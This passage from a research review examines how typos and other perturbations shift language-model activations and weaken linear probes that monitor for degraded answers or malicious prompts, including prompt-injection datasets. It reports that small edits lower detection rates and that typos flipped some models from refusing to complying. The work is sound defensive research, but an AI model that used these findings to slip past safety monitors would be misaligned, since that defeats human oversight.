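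CKA fell as the perturbation rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Part of this ranking is an artefact of tokenization. CKA needs the clean and perturbed activation matrices to have the same number of rows, so Chan and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens. If a typo splits a word into two tokens, every later token moves down a row, and CKA compares its activation with the clean activation of a neighbouring token. In an invented example with one coordinate, four tokens have the activations 4, 0, 0, 0. Adding a token with activation 0 at the start and cutting back to four tokens gives 0, 4, 0, 0. CKA drops from 1 to 1/9, although the model represents the original tokens exactly as before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which affects all their edits except token substitution and shuffling.

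Their other internal measure is intrinsic dimension, which estimates in how many independent directions the activations spread out locally. For each of N activations, one finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest:

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In a high-dimensional cloud of points, a point's second-nearest neighbour (at distance r₂) is only slightly further away than its nearest (at distance r₁). The estimated dimension is 2 if ln(r₂/r₁) averages 0.5, and 20 if it averages 0.05. This measure doesn't require matching tokens between versions, so a displaced row can't distort it in the same way.

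The dimension doesn't track harm to the output either. In GPT-2, random tokens raised the dimension most. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered it in the early layers, even though they changed the generated text more than any other edit. Under token and word substitution, the dimension also changed more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, yet NLL rose less in the GPT-2 models, with a difference of 0.86 for 30% random tokens. Some of that gap is probably because Qwen's vocabulary is about three times as large, which makes random tokens harder to guess.

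### Different replacements at the same positions

The fairest comparison holds the kind, number and position of the edits fixed. Chan and colleagues did this with the HotFlip attack, which picks token positions at random. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 50 replacements expected to raise the passage's NLL most, tries them, and keeps the best one if it raises NLL. For each replacement, they put a random token at the same position in a control passage.

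The attack maximises NLL, so it is expected to produce a higher NLL than the controls (11.03 against 8.52 for the smallest GPT-2 at a 30% rate). Output divergence is more informative because the attack isn't designed to increase it. At a 5% rate, divergence was 0.24 to 0.26 across the six models, compared with 0.18 for the controls. At 30%, it was 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 or 0.58. In the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, the one case with internal measurements, the attack also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension more than the controls did. Misaligned tokens can't explain this, because every replacement swaps one token for one token.

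Among edits of one kind, those that disturb the activations more also change the output more, on average. The experiment doesn't show that the size of the shift can be used to identify the worst passages. It also can't separate the effect of size from that of direction, because the replacements are chosen using a gradient to push the activations in a harmful direction.

### How a model absorbs a large early shift

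A misspelt word may produce entirely different token vectors without degrading the output, because a model's first layers have to assemble words from fragments anyway. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama2-7B, they checked whether the last fragment's activation was closest to the vocabulary vector for the whole word. By layer 15 of 32, it was for more than 80% of the split words. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter instead, it was for about 40%.

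The reassembly happens in two stages. In the first two layers, the last fragment attends strongly to the fragments before it. Feedforward steps then add a vector for the whole word, which gradually takes over the activation. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a similar two-stage process in twelve models, though only for words that also exist as a single token. It also reports that a linear readout of early layers can detect whether the reassembly worked. For monitoring, this may be a more useful signal than how far the activation moved at the start.

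Once the model has recovered the intended word, later tokens can receive nearly the same information as in the clean prompt. This fits David and colleagues' finding that the large rotation at a typo fades within a few tokens. In Hu and colleagues' terms, such a model has a gain below 1.

Some of the internal change may even be the repair itself. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the components responsible. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside a feedforward step. The researchers compared each neuron's activity on clean definitions, on definitions with a typo, and on correctly spelt ones that they had split into as many tokens as the misspelt version. A neuron's score was

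Δ = activity(typo) − max(activity(clean), activity(split))

so a neuron that responded only to the extra tokens scored low. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

Silencing these neurons in Gemma 2 2B cut accuracy on definitions with one typo from 0.86 to 0.73, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 1.00 to 0.84. In the 9B and 27B versions too, clean accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy with typos. The neurons evidently help process words in general, not just misspelled ones.

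Tsuji and colleagues also looked for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, whose attention changed with typos. The heads that stood out most spread their attention more widely over the context. In Gemma 2 27B, silencing these heads lowered accuracy with typos from 0.95 to 0.67, but silencing the same number of random heads lowered it further, to 0.33. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so one important head among the random ones could explain the larger drop.

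More activity in typo neurons can accompany success or failure, depending on the layer. In the 9B and 27B Gemma models, the early layers contained more typo neurons when the answer was wrong, but in all three Gemma models, layers between about 20% and 40% of the way up contained more when the answer was right. These patterns are tentative because each group had only 100 examples. Tsuji and colleagues also say their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt. Summing all the changes into one distance would combine both kinds.

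Chan and colleagues also found that the attention heads that react to a perturbation are not necessarily the ones that matter to the output. They scored GPT-2's 144 heads for several functions, including induction and copying. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while copying heads make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. When the researchers replaced 30% of tokens at random, heads with higher induction scores tended to spread their attention more (a correlation of 0.57). Restoring a head's clean output undid more of the rise in NLL for heads with higher copying scores (0.74), but not for those with higher induction scores (−0.15).

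### Large shifts that help

A large shift can also improve the answer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on classifying Ukrainian news items, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and measured the cosine distance between the activations in the two cases. Across ten models, this distance correlated at only 0.20 with the change in accuracy. IBM's Granite 8B had the largest shift, 0.61, and gained 23.5 percentage points of accuracy.

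Much of the distance may reflect prompt length. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length, which produced 79% of the shift in Llama 3.3 70B. Models with larger shifts after subtracting the effect of random text gained more from the examples (a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.50 without Granite). Only Llama lost accuracy on the news task, by about five answers out of 204, so the correlations mostly compare large gains with small ones and don't establish what predicts harm. The length control is still worth copying, because a detector for irrelevant added sentences would otherwise react partly to prompt length.

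Results from models that read images suggest that the size of an internal shift may be a fair guide to how disruptive a kind of edit is. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered the pictures in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3-VL-2B, laying text over the picture produced the largest shifts and changed 19.2% of answers, though the other four in five stayed the same. Moving or cropping the picture produced small shifts and changed about 6%. Moving the picture made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so a detector of changed answers would flag nearly as many corrections as new errors.

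### Failures compared with survivors

The most direct test compares perturbed inputs that made the answer wrong with perturbed inputs that didn't. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, using school mathematics problems with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar noise. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and measured the cosine distance between the clean and noisy versions.

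In two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the distance was large at first, and the later layers reduced it by between a fifth and three fifths. In the other three, Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew towards the output, except with homophones. The models in which the distance grew were not more fragile. On three further types of typo, Llama's final distance was more than four times Phi's, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi only 60% to 72%. An alarm threshold that suits one model would therefore be badly wrong for another.

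In the first 15 layers of Phi-3.5, failures and survivors had moved about equally far for most kinds of noise. They separated only from about layer 20, which may be because the layers in between absorb some of the shifts. Near the output, the failures' average distance was larger by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, and by 0.9 for homophones. If the distances in both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, a gap of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66, and a detector based on distance would catch only 3% or 4% of the failures at a 1% false positive rate.

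This supports using the size of a late shift as one input to a predictor for a single model, as Hu and colleagues do, but not as an alarm by itself. It doesn't support comparing sizes between models, between prompts of different lengths, or at layers where the model hasn't finished reassembling the words. A deployed monitor would probably do worse, because all these distances are paired scores. In an unpaired score, ordinary differences between prompts could easily hide a gap of half a standard deviation.

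## Which token the probe should read

The size of the displacement δ depends on both the edit and the token at which δ is measured. A probe that reads a single token may therefore overreact to a typo next to that token and miss one further away.

The closest study of this problem is David and colleagues' work on typos, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. Their probe detects malicious requests, but their measurements of the activations matter for linear probes trained on any labels, because δ depends only on the model, the edit, and the layer and token the probe reads.

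### How far a typo's effect reaches

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, at up to four positions per prompt. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, and compared the two versions at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

At the edited token, the typo turned the activation by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changed its length. If both activations have length R and the angle between them is θ, the law of cosines gives

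‖δ‖² = 2R² − 2R² cos θ = 4R² sin²(θ/2)

‖δ‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

The 44.2° angle in the "Crance" example therefore corresponds to a displacement δ of length 2R sin 22.1°, or about 0.75R. This displacement changes a probe's score by at most ‖w‖ times its length, and by less unless δ is parallel to w.

The rotation faded quickly over the following tokens. In Llama, it fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens at all four layers. The other two models showed a similar decline, with some bumps at Qwen's intermediate layers. A likely reason is that later tokens attend to the whole prompt, so one altered token contributes only a small part of the information they receive.

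Many probes read the end-of-turn token, a marker that the chat format places after the user's message. How far this token's activation turns depends mainly on how close the edit is and how severe. These are the averages for the last layer of Llama:

| Edit | Distance to end-of-turn token | Rotation there |
|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced by its neighbour | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
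| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 token | 26.4° |

The slash moves the activation three quarters as far as switching to a different prompt does (34.6°). At the punctuation mark itself, the two replacements rotated the activation by 24.7° and 59.9°, so between a third and a half of the effect remained after the first step.

The 43° to 56° range comes from the edited token, although David and colleagues attribute it to the end-of-turn token in their discussion. Their averages at the end-of-turn token are the 3° to 26° in the table. Single prompts can exceed these averages. The 44.2° for "Crance" was measured at the end-of-turn token, but in that short question only the question mark separates the misspelt word from that token. Other edits may also have contributed, because the example appears under a heading for messages with three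 or four edits, although the printed question contains only one.

The effects of several typos add up. When two typos were about 15 or 25 tokens apart, the rotation matched that of a single typo until the second typo, then settled at 1.8 to 2 times that level.

### Why detections fall while AUROC barely moves

To test a probe, David and colleagues combined up to five edits in each message: replacing the final question mark with a full stop, making a typo in the last word, making another a few words earlier, misplacing a capital, and adding or removing a final full stop. The edits changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. They fitted a linear probe to the end-of-turn activations of clean messages at Llama's last layer and tested it on held-out messages from the same 29 datasets.

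| | Clean | With the bundle of edits |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |

AUROC is the average, over all malicious messages, of the share of benign messages that each one outscores. Suppose 12% of malicious messages go from outscoring 99.5% of benign ones to outscoring 95%. All of them drop below the threshold for a 1% FPR, so the TPR at that threshold falls by 12 points. AUROC falls by only 0.12 × 0.045 = 0.0054, close to the drop of 0.0055 that David and colleagues measured. The real messages seem to have behaved similarly, since 11.3% of malicious messages scored between the thresholds for a 5% and a 1% FPR with the edits.

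The median malicious message's score barely changed, but the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some benign scores also rose, so the operator has to set a higher threshold. The 85.4% already accounts for a new threshold, so recalibrating the threshold can't close the gap.

A more flexible classifier didn't help either. David and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that read the same token, and it lost 12.5 points. The weakness therefore came from the choice of token.

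### Reading more than one token

The obvious remedy is to read several tokens and pool their scores. Kramár and colleagues set out the main options for their Gemini probes. If s_j is the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens, then

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

attention = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_n s_n

maximum = the largest s_j

The attention weights a_j are positive and sum to 1. The probe computes them from the activations:

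a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_k)

Here y_j is the activation of token j after passing through a small MLP, and q is a vector trained to give informative tokens more weight. Attention and maximum probes usually have several heads, each with its own weights, and add up the heads' outputs.

Averaging dilutes a change at one token. If a typo raises one of 16 token scores by 8, the mean rises by 0.5. But if scattered typos raise eight of the scores by 8, the mean rises by 4. David and colleagues tested both situations, using the bundle for edits near the end and a typo in every second word for spread-out edits. The figures are percentage points lost from the TPR at 1% FPR:

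| Readout | Edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The end-of-turn probe lost less when the message had far more typos, probably because the final punctuation was intact. All the pooled readouts performed well with edits near the end, but spread-out edits degraded all of them to some extent. The attention and maximum readouts did best on spread-out edits, but their losses varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points between test splits, so their lead over the 16-token mean may be due to chance.

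The averaged MLP lost 16.8 points, more than the probe that read a single token. David and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which weights all tokens equally and so can't favour the undamaged ones. That can't be the full explanation, because the 16-token mean also weights its tokens equally and lost only 4.5 points. The two averaging probes differ in both the number of tokens and the classifier. No one has tested a linear probe on the mean of the whole message, which would separate these causes.

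Pooling also dilutes the signal the probe is meant to find. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long prompts with requests for cyberattack help hidden in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Readout | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
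| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Taking the maximum token score catches a short harmful passage in a long prompt, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt almost always. As a compromise, the last readout in the table computes an attention-weighted mean over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, with a 1.3% miss rate and a 1.2% false alarm rate, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The same trade-off between dilution and false alarms would probably apply to a degradation probe when a long document contains a single damaging edit.

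### Training on typos and reading after a suffix

David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the single-token linear probe. One was to train it on messages that each had one to four kinds of random edit near the end. This probe's TPR at 1% FPR was 93.8% on the bundle, 3.7 points below its score on clean messages. The builder has to guess which edits users will make, and even edits of a kind used in training lowered the TPR by up to 3.7 points.

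The other remedy was to move the readout token further from the edits by adding a suffix, a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens, after the user's message. The probe read the last token of the suffix. The suffix would normally affect the model's answer, but the operator can prevent this by deleting its keys and values after the probe has read the activation. Keys and values are vectors that the model stores for each token while reading a prompt, and later tokens use them when they attend to that token. With the suffix's keys and values deleted, the model answers as though the suffix had never been there.

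They refitted the probe at the new position, where its TPR at 1% FPR was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% with the bundle. They report this test only for the bundle, so it is unclear how well the suffix works when there are typos throughout a message.

Distance from the edit may not be the only reason it works. In a test on 100 prompts, placing the suffix in a separate system message instead of the user's message roughly halved the rotation at its last token. This reduced the rotation by about 9°, so about 9° must have remained, more than the 4.7° measured ten tokens after a typo in the earlier test. The refitted probe may rely on directions that typos disturb less.

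The suffix takes little extra computation. When the model processed one prompt at a time, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds for prompts of 75 to 1,530 tokens. In batches of 32, it added 71 milliseconds for the shortest prompts, about 35% of their processing time, and 135 milliseconds for the longest, about 3%. It also needed 3.75 megabytes of memory per request.

### Performance on unseen datasets

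All these tests used messages from the datasets that supplied the training data. David and colleagues repeated them while holding out one dataset at a time, a protocol they took from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Accuracy here covers messages from all the held-out datasets, while the other columns are averages over the seven that contain both malicious and benign messages.

| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR, clean | TPR at 1% FPR, bundle |
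|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn token | 77.5% | 0.814 | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 80.0% | 0.863 | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | 79.8% | 0.844 | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Attention over all tokens | 81.0% | 0.918 | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Maximum over all tokens | 82.1% | 0.879 | 44.3% | 43.4% |

Switching to a new dataset reduced detection much more than typos did. The bundle of edits lowered the end-of-turn probe's detection rate by only 3.5 points here, partly because the rate was already near zero on some datasets. On BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables with planted instructions, the probe caught 2.4% of malicious messages before the edits. On two datasets where it started above 80%, the bundle lowered the rate by 8 and 11 points, similar to the original drop of 12.

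Pooling helped on average but not on every dataset. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the end-of-turn probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools, while the maximum readout caught 6.6%. On a set of harmless requests involving tools, the end-of-turn probe correctly passed only 7.3%, while the maximum readout passed 99.9%.

The suffix raised the single-token probe's accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% and its clean TPR at 1% FPR from 38.9% to 47.2%, but it did not make the probe more resistant to typos. The bundle lowered its TPR by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it, in both cases between 9% and 10% of the clean TPR. The near-complete protection in the original test therefore may not extend to messages unlike those in the training data.

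### What a stable readout may miss

Ignoring typos helps a probe detect malicious intent, but a degradation probe has to react to typos that make the answer worse.

Some of the typos in these tests changed the answer. David and colleagues gave their three models 50 ordinary and 50 harmful prompts, each in clean form, with the bundle, and with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the responses to the clean and misspelt versions. It judged that the model had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. Equivalence ranged from 82% to 96% with the bundle and from 50% to 76% with the heavier typos, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

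The judge wasn't asked about quality, but some changes were clearly for the worse. In 27 of the 294 pairs with harmful prompts, the typos switched the model between refusing and complying, and in 15 of those they led it to comply.

If typos hardly change the activation at a readout token, a probe there may therefore miss the damaging typos too. This is an inference, because none of these experiments fitted a probe to degraded answers and compared readout tokens. A smaller change alone wouldn't be a problem, since the builder could fit larger weights. The probe would lose information only if the change caused by damaging typos shrank more than the ordinary differences between prompts did.

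The opposite is also possible. A typo that the model resolves may leave little trace in later tokens, while an unresolved one may continue to affect them. Probing a later token would then filter out mainly the harmless effects. The published decay curves can't settle this because they average over all typos, whether or not the answer changed.

Harmful rewrites of multiple-choice questions affect the activation at the last token, since restoring that activation to its value for the original question at layer 54 corrected most of Qwen3-32B's failures. In a later experiment on 601 rewrites of ReClor questions, Hu and colleagues measured how much of a rewrite's effect is due to this activation. The full rewrite changed the margin between the correct option and its strongest competitor by 1.15 on average. Inserting only the rewritten question's last-token activation at layer 54 into the run on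 the original question changed the margin by an amount that differed from the full effect by 0.39 on average.

At layer 52, two layers earlier, the last token carried less of the damage. Replacing only its clean activation changed the margin by 0.54 on average, while replacing only the other tokens' activations changed it by 0.78. Much of the damage had not yet reached the last token, so a probe reading that token at layer 52 could easily miss damage that arrives in later layers. Multiple-choice questions also favour probing the last token, because the model has to produce the answer letter directly from it. When the model writes a longer answer, the damage may not be visible until later.

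### Which layer, and which last token

So the best token may depend on the layer. Fomin compared five layers of Llama-3.1-8B on malicious prompts, holding out one dataset at a time. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

| Layer | Accuracy, all datasets | Accuracy, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 81.8% | 63.1% |
| 27 | 82.3% | 59.9% |
| 25 | 74.2% | 14.2% |
| 23 | 71.9% | 7.9% |
| 19 | 71.6% | 7.4% |

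The probe scores 7.6 points higher at layer 31 than at layer 25, but about 7.0 of those points come from one dataset, BIPIA, which supplies a seventh of the messages. On most of the other datasets, the choice of layer mattered far less. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 50 (83.0% accuracy) did about as well as the last layer, 79 (82.5%).

"The last token" is ambiguous in Llama's chat format, where the end-of-turn marker is followed by four more tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Reading the last of these four instead of the end-of-turn marker lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.9% at layer 31, and from 82.3% to 76.5% at layer 27. The effect again varied by dataset. At layer 31, accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on emails with planted instructions but rose from 43% to 65% on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

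A builder can combine layers instead of choosing one. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested this on nine models and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts, using the final prompt token. The average AUROC was 0.933 for the last layer, 0.941 for the best single layer, and 0.954 for a weighted sum of linear scores from every layer. The paper's own method, which summarises how such scores change across the layers, reached 0.955. Its advantage over the best single layer was larger at strict thresholds. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 6.4 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

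The change in scores from layer to layer added little to that result. This is consistent with gain being useful in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because gain compares two versions of a question, while Sim and Park followed the scores of a single prompt.

For degradation itself, the best evidence on layers comes from Hu and colleagues. In 72 failed rewrites, they moved the last token's activation towards its clean counterpart by the same distance at each of six layers of Qwen3-32B. The average gain in answer margin was 0.02 at layer 40, 0.04 at layer 48, 0.16 at layer 50, 0.27 at layer 52, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. Layer 54 was also where their score predicted failures best, although its relative depth didn't carry over to Gemma.

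## When probes transfer to new perturbations, datasets and models

The layer that worked best in Qwen3-32B was a worse choice in Gemma, and a probe's weights may also transfer poorly. Developers fit the weights to particular perturbations, datasets and failures in one model, but users will send inputs that differ from the training data. There are four kinds of transfer, and a probe that succeeds at one may fail at another.

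### Four kinds of transfer

A probe has transferred to new perturbations if, for example, it was fitted on typos and also flags damaging paraphrases. That would show that the probe responds to something both kinds of damage share, not only to the rare tokens that typos produce. The evidence from language models is limited. Hu and colleagues' score transferred to held-out types of rewrite, but computing it requires the clean question. Li, Dai and colleagues' fitted direction ranked paraphrases only moderately well.

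Transfer to new tasks or datasets would show that the probe doesn't depend on the subject matter, phrasing or format of its training data. Even Hu and colleagues' three-part score, which contains no direction, didn't reliably beat the answer margin when they moved it from MMLU to ReClor.

Transfer to another model can mean reusing the weights or only the recipe. A weight vector has a meaning only in the coordinates of the model that it came from, and 4,096 weights can't score an activation with 5,120 coordinates at all. Reusing weights is therefore realistic mainly between a model and its fine-tuned versions. For an unrelated model, the builder repeats the procedure with new activations and usually new labels. Success then shows that the method works in both models, but the old probe is of no use in the new one. (Hu and colleagues could apply one score to both Qwen and Gemma because its inputs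 are three standardised numbers.)

Finally, a probe fitted on one kind of failure, such as wrong answers, might detect another, such as needless refusals or broken code. Such transfer would be the strongest evidence that activations contain a general sign of degradation.

### Controls against shortcuts

A probe can do well on a test by relying on a shortcut, a difference between the classes that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Llorente-Saguer found one while preparing the data for *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Every request in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, ended with a full stop, while almost none did in Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. A classifier that used only the final punctuation told the two sets apart with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but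 other differences between datasets may be harder to spot.

One control for shortcuts is to hold out a whole family of data, such as a type of edit or a dataset. If a probe relies on full stops, a random split won't reveal it, because the same full stops appear in the training and test data. Holding out a family removes only the shortcuts specific to that family. If every harmful dataset is about crime and every harmless one is about cookery, a probe that detects crime vocabulary will still do well on a held-out dataset.

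The builder can deal with that problem by testing the probe on matched text, meaning pairs that share their topic and phrasing but have different labels. For degradation, a pair could be two copies of a question, each with a different typo, where only one typo makes the model's answer wrong.

Shuffling the labels helps to detect memorisation. If each test example has a near copy in the training data, the builder can give each original and its copy the same random label, then refit and retest the probe. These labels are arbitrary, so an AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the probe recognises the copies. This control can't show whether the probe relies on the full stops, because shuffling also breaks their link with the label.

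The last control is to fix the threshold before testing. Suppose harmful prompts score about 5 in the training data and harmless ones about 1, so the builder sets the threshold at 3. In a new dataset, harmful prompts score about 2 and harmless ones about −2. The AUROC is still perfect, but the probe flags none of the harmful prompts. If labelled examples from the new dataset are available, an operator could use them to choose a new threshold.

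### An early-warning test on a robot

The closest test of early warning is *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. Its target is failure at a robot task, so it concerns degradation. The researchers changed only the camera image, not the instruction, the simulated objects or the rule for success. Occlusion, the main stress test, put a black rectangle over part of the image. Camera jitter shifted the image sideways or vertically, and a colour shift rescaled its red, green and blue channels. Each condition had 100 episodes, 20 for each of five simulated manipulation tasks.

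At every step, the researchers recorded the intermediate values inside one feedforward step as OpenVLA produced its last action token. If an episode failed at step τ, the probe had to give high scores to the steps t with

0 ≤ τ − t ≤ 15

and lower scores to the other steps. Simple rules determined τ. They looked for a grasp of the wrong object, a dropped object or a lack of progress, and otherwise used the time limit. Nobody checked these times by hand. The fitting run also used a 20-step window by mistake, so the probe learnt a slightly different target from the one in the test.

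The study compares three scores. The mean-difference score projects each step's activation onto the difference between the means of failed and successful episodes, where each episode contributes one averaged activation. The logistic probe is trained on the labels of individual steps. Action disagreement measures how much the robot's proposed actions vary under small random changes to the image, and doesn't use the activations.

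These are the AUROCs within failed episodes, with both activation scores fitted on occlusion:

| Score | Occlusion, layer 8 | Occlusion, layer 10 | Occlusion, layer 16 | Camera jitter, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Logistic probe | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 | 0.689 |

Action disagreement scored 0.496 under occlusion, which is chance. The colour shift caused no failures, so it couldn't test anything.

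Under jitter, the logistic probe lost nearly all of its large advantage over the mean-difference score, which performed almost as well as before. When the researchers included successful jitter episodes, the mean difference was slightly ahead, scoring 0.731 to the logistic probe's 0.725. The logistic probe's average precision, roughly the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, fell from 0.352 to 0.062. Most of what the logistic probe had learnt beyond the mean difference was evidently specific to the occlusion runs.

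This may be because the fitting and test runs used the same tasks, random seed and starting positions. If the robot failed at step 140 from one starting position in the fitting run, it probably failed at about the same step in the test run. A probe could then score well by detecting the starting position and how far the task had got. The software determined each image change from the seed, task, episode and step, so the test run could show the same rectangle at the same moment as the fitting run. A probe could also use that rectangle to predict when the robot would fail.

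Jitter removes the rectangles but keeps the starting positions. The score of 0.689 therefore shows that the probe wasn't responding only to occlusion, but it may still reflect a familiar scene, general image quality or elapsed time. Elapsed time matters because in an episode that ran into the time limit, the steps to be flagged are the last ones. A shuffled-label test could check for scene recognition by giving each starting position a random failure time and using that time in both runs. A probe that still did well would be recognising the starting position. The researchers report no such test, and they describe their result as separability in past data, not as prediction on independent episodes.

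The alarm also went off too often. It required two consecutive steps with scores above the 95th percentile of those from runs with an unaltered image, but the layer-16 logistic probe still raised 3.32 warnings per episode in those same runs. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed even with a clear view, but an operator could not easily tell which.

### Tests on unseen datasets

The other experiments here have more data, but their target is harmful or malicious prompts, not degradation.

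Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts learn surface patterns. They read the last token at the last layer of seven models, and trained classifiers to separate Alpaca from one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. This gave 14 probes, whose accuracy had the following ranges:

| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
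| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (unseen, harmless) | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench (unseen, malicious) | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (unseen, malicious) | 0.4–43.4% |

On the malicious datasets, accuracy is the share of prompts caught, so every probe missed more than half of the prompts. One likely reason is that Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that learnt to tell questions from instructions would do very well in training and then classify most AdvBench prompts as harmless.

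Wang and colleagues tested for such patterns by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. Single words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

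A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The probes could therefore have reached high accuracy without any information about harm, though this doesn't prove that they used the same cues as the classifier.

Training on more datasets helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious, and fitted logistic probes for prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests. An ordinary random split into training and test data gave much higher AUROCs than holding out one dataset at a time:

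| Model | Random split | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools the prompts from all held-out datasets, so easy harmless datasets can raise its values. David and colleagues' average, which covers only the datasets that contain both classes, was lower.

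Fomin's data offered many shortcuts, because six of the 17 datasets left after a merger of two were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless. A classifier could label any prompt from these 11 by recognising its dataset. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's last-layer activations 89% of the time. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of planted email instructions and fell by 34 on InjecAgent, the dataset of attacks hidden in tool output. Accuracy on unseen datasets should have risen if the removed directions had carried only shortcuts, so the directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack.

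Fomin tried six other remedies, including different weightings of the training examples, and the best gained 0.7 points. A Mahalanobis-distance detector, which doesn't use a trained direction, was 5.8 points less accurate than the logistic probe on unseen datasets.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports much better transfer from far less data. Llorente-Saguer took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and represented each by the maximum of every coordinate over its tokens. One direction was the difference of means. The other maximised a smooth version of the AUROC,

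average of σ(w·(x⁺ − x⁻)) over all pairs of a harmful x⁺ and a harmless x⁻

where σ is the logistic function. A pair counts for nearly 1 if the harmful request scores much higher and for nearly 0 if it scores much lower. Averaged over 12 small models, this direction had the following AUROCs:

| Harmful requests | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
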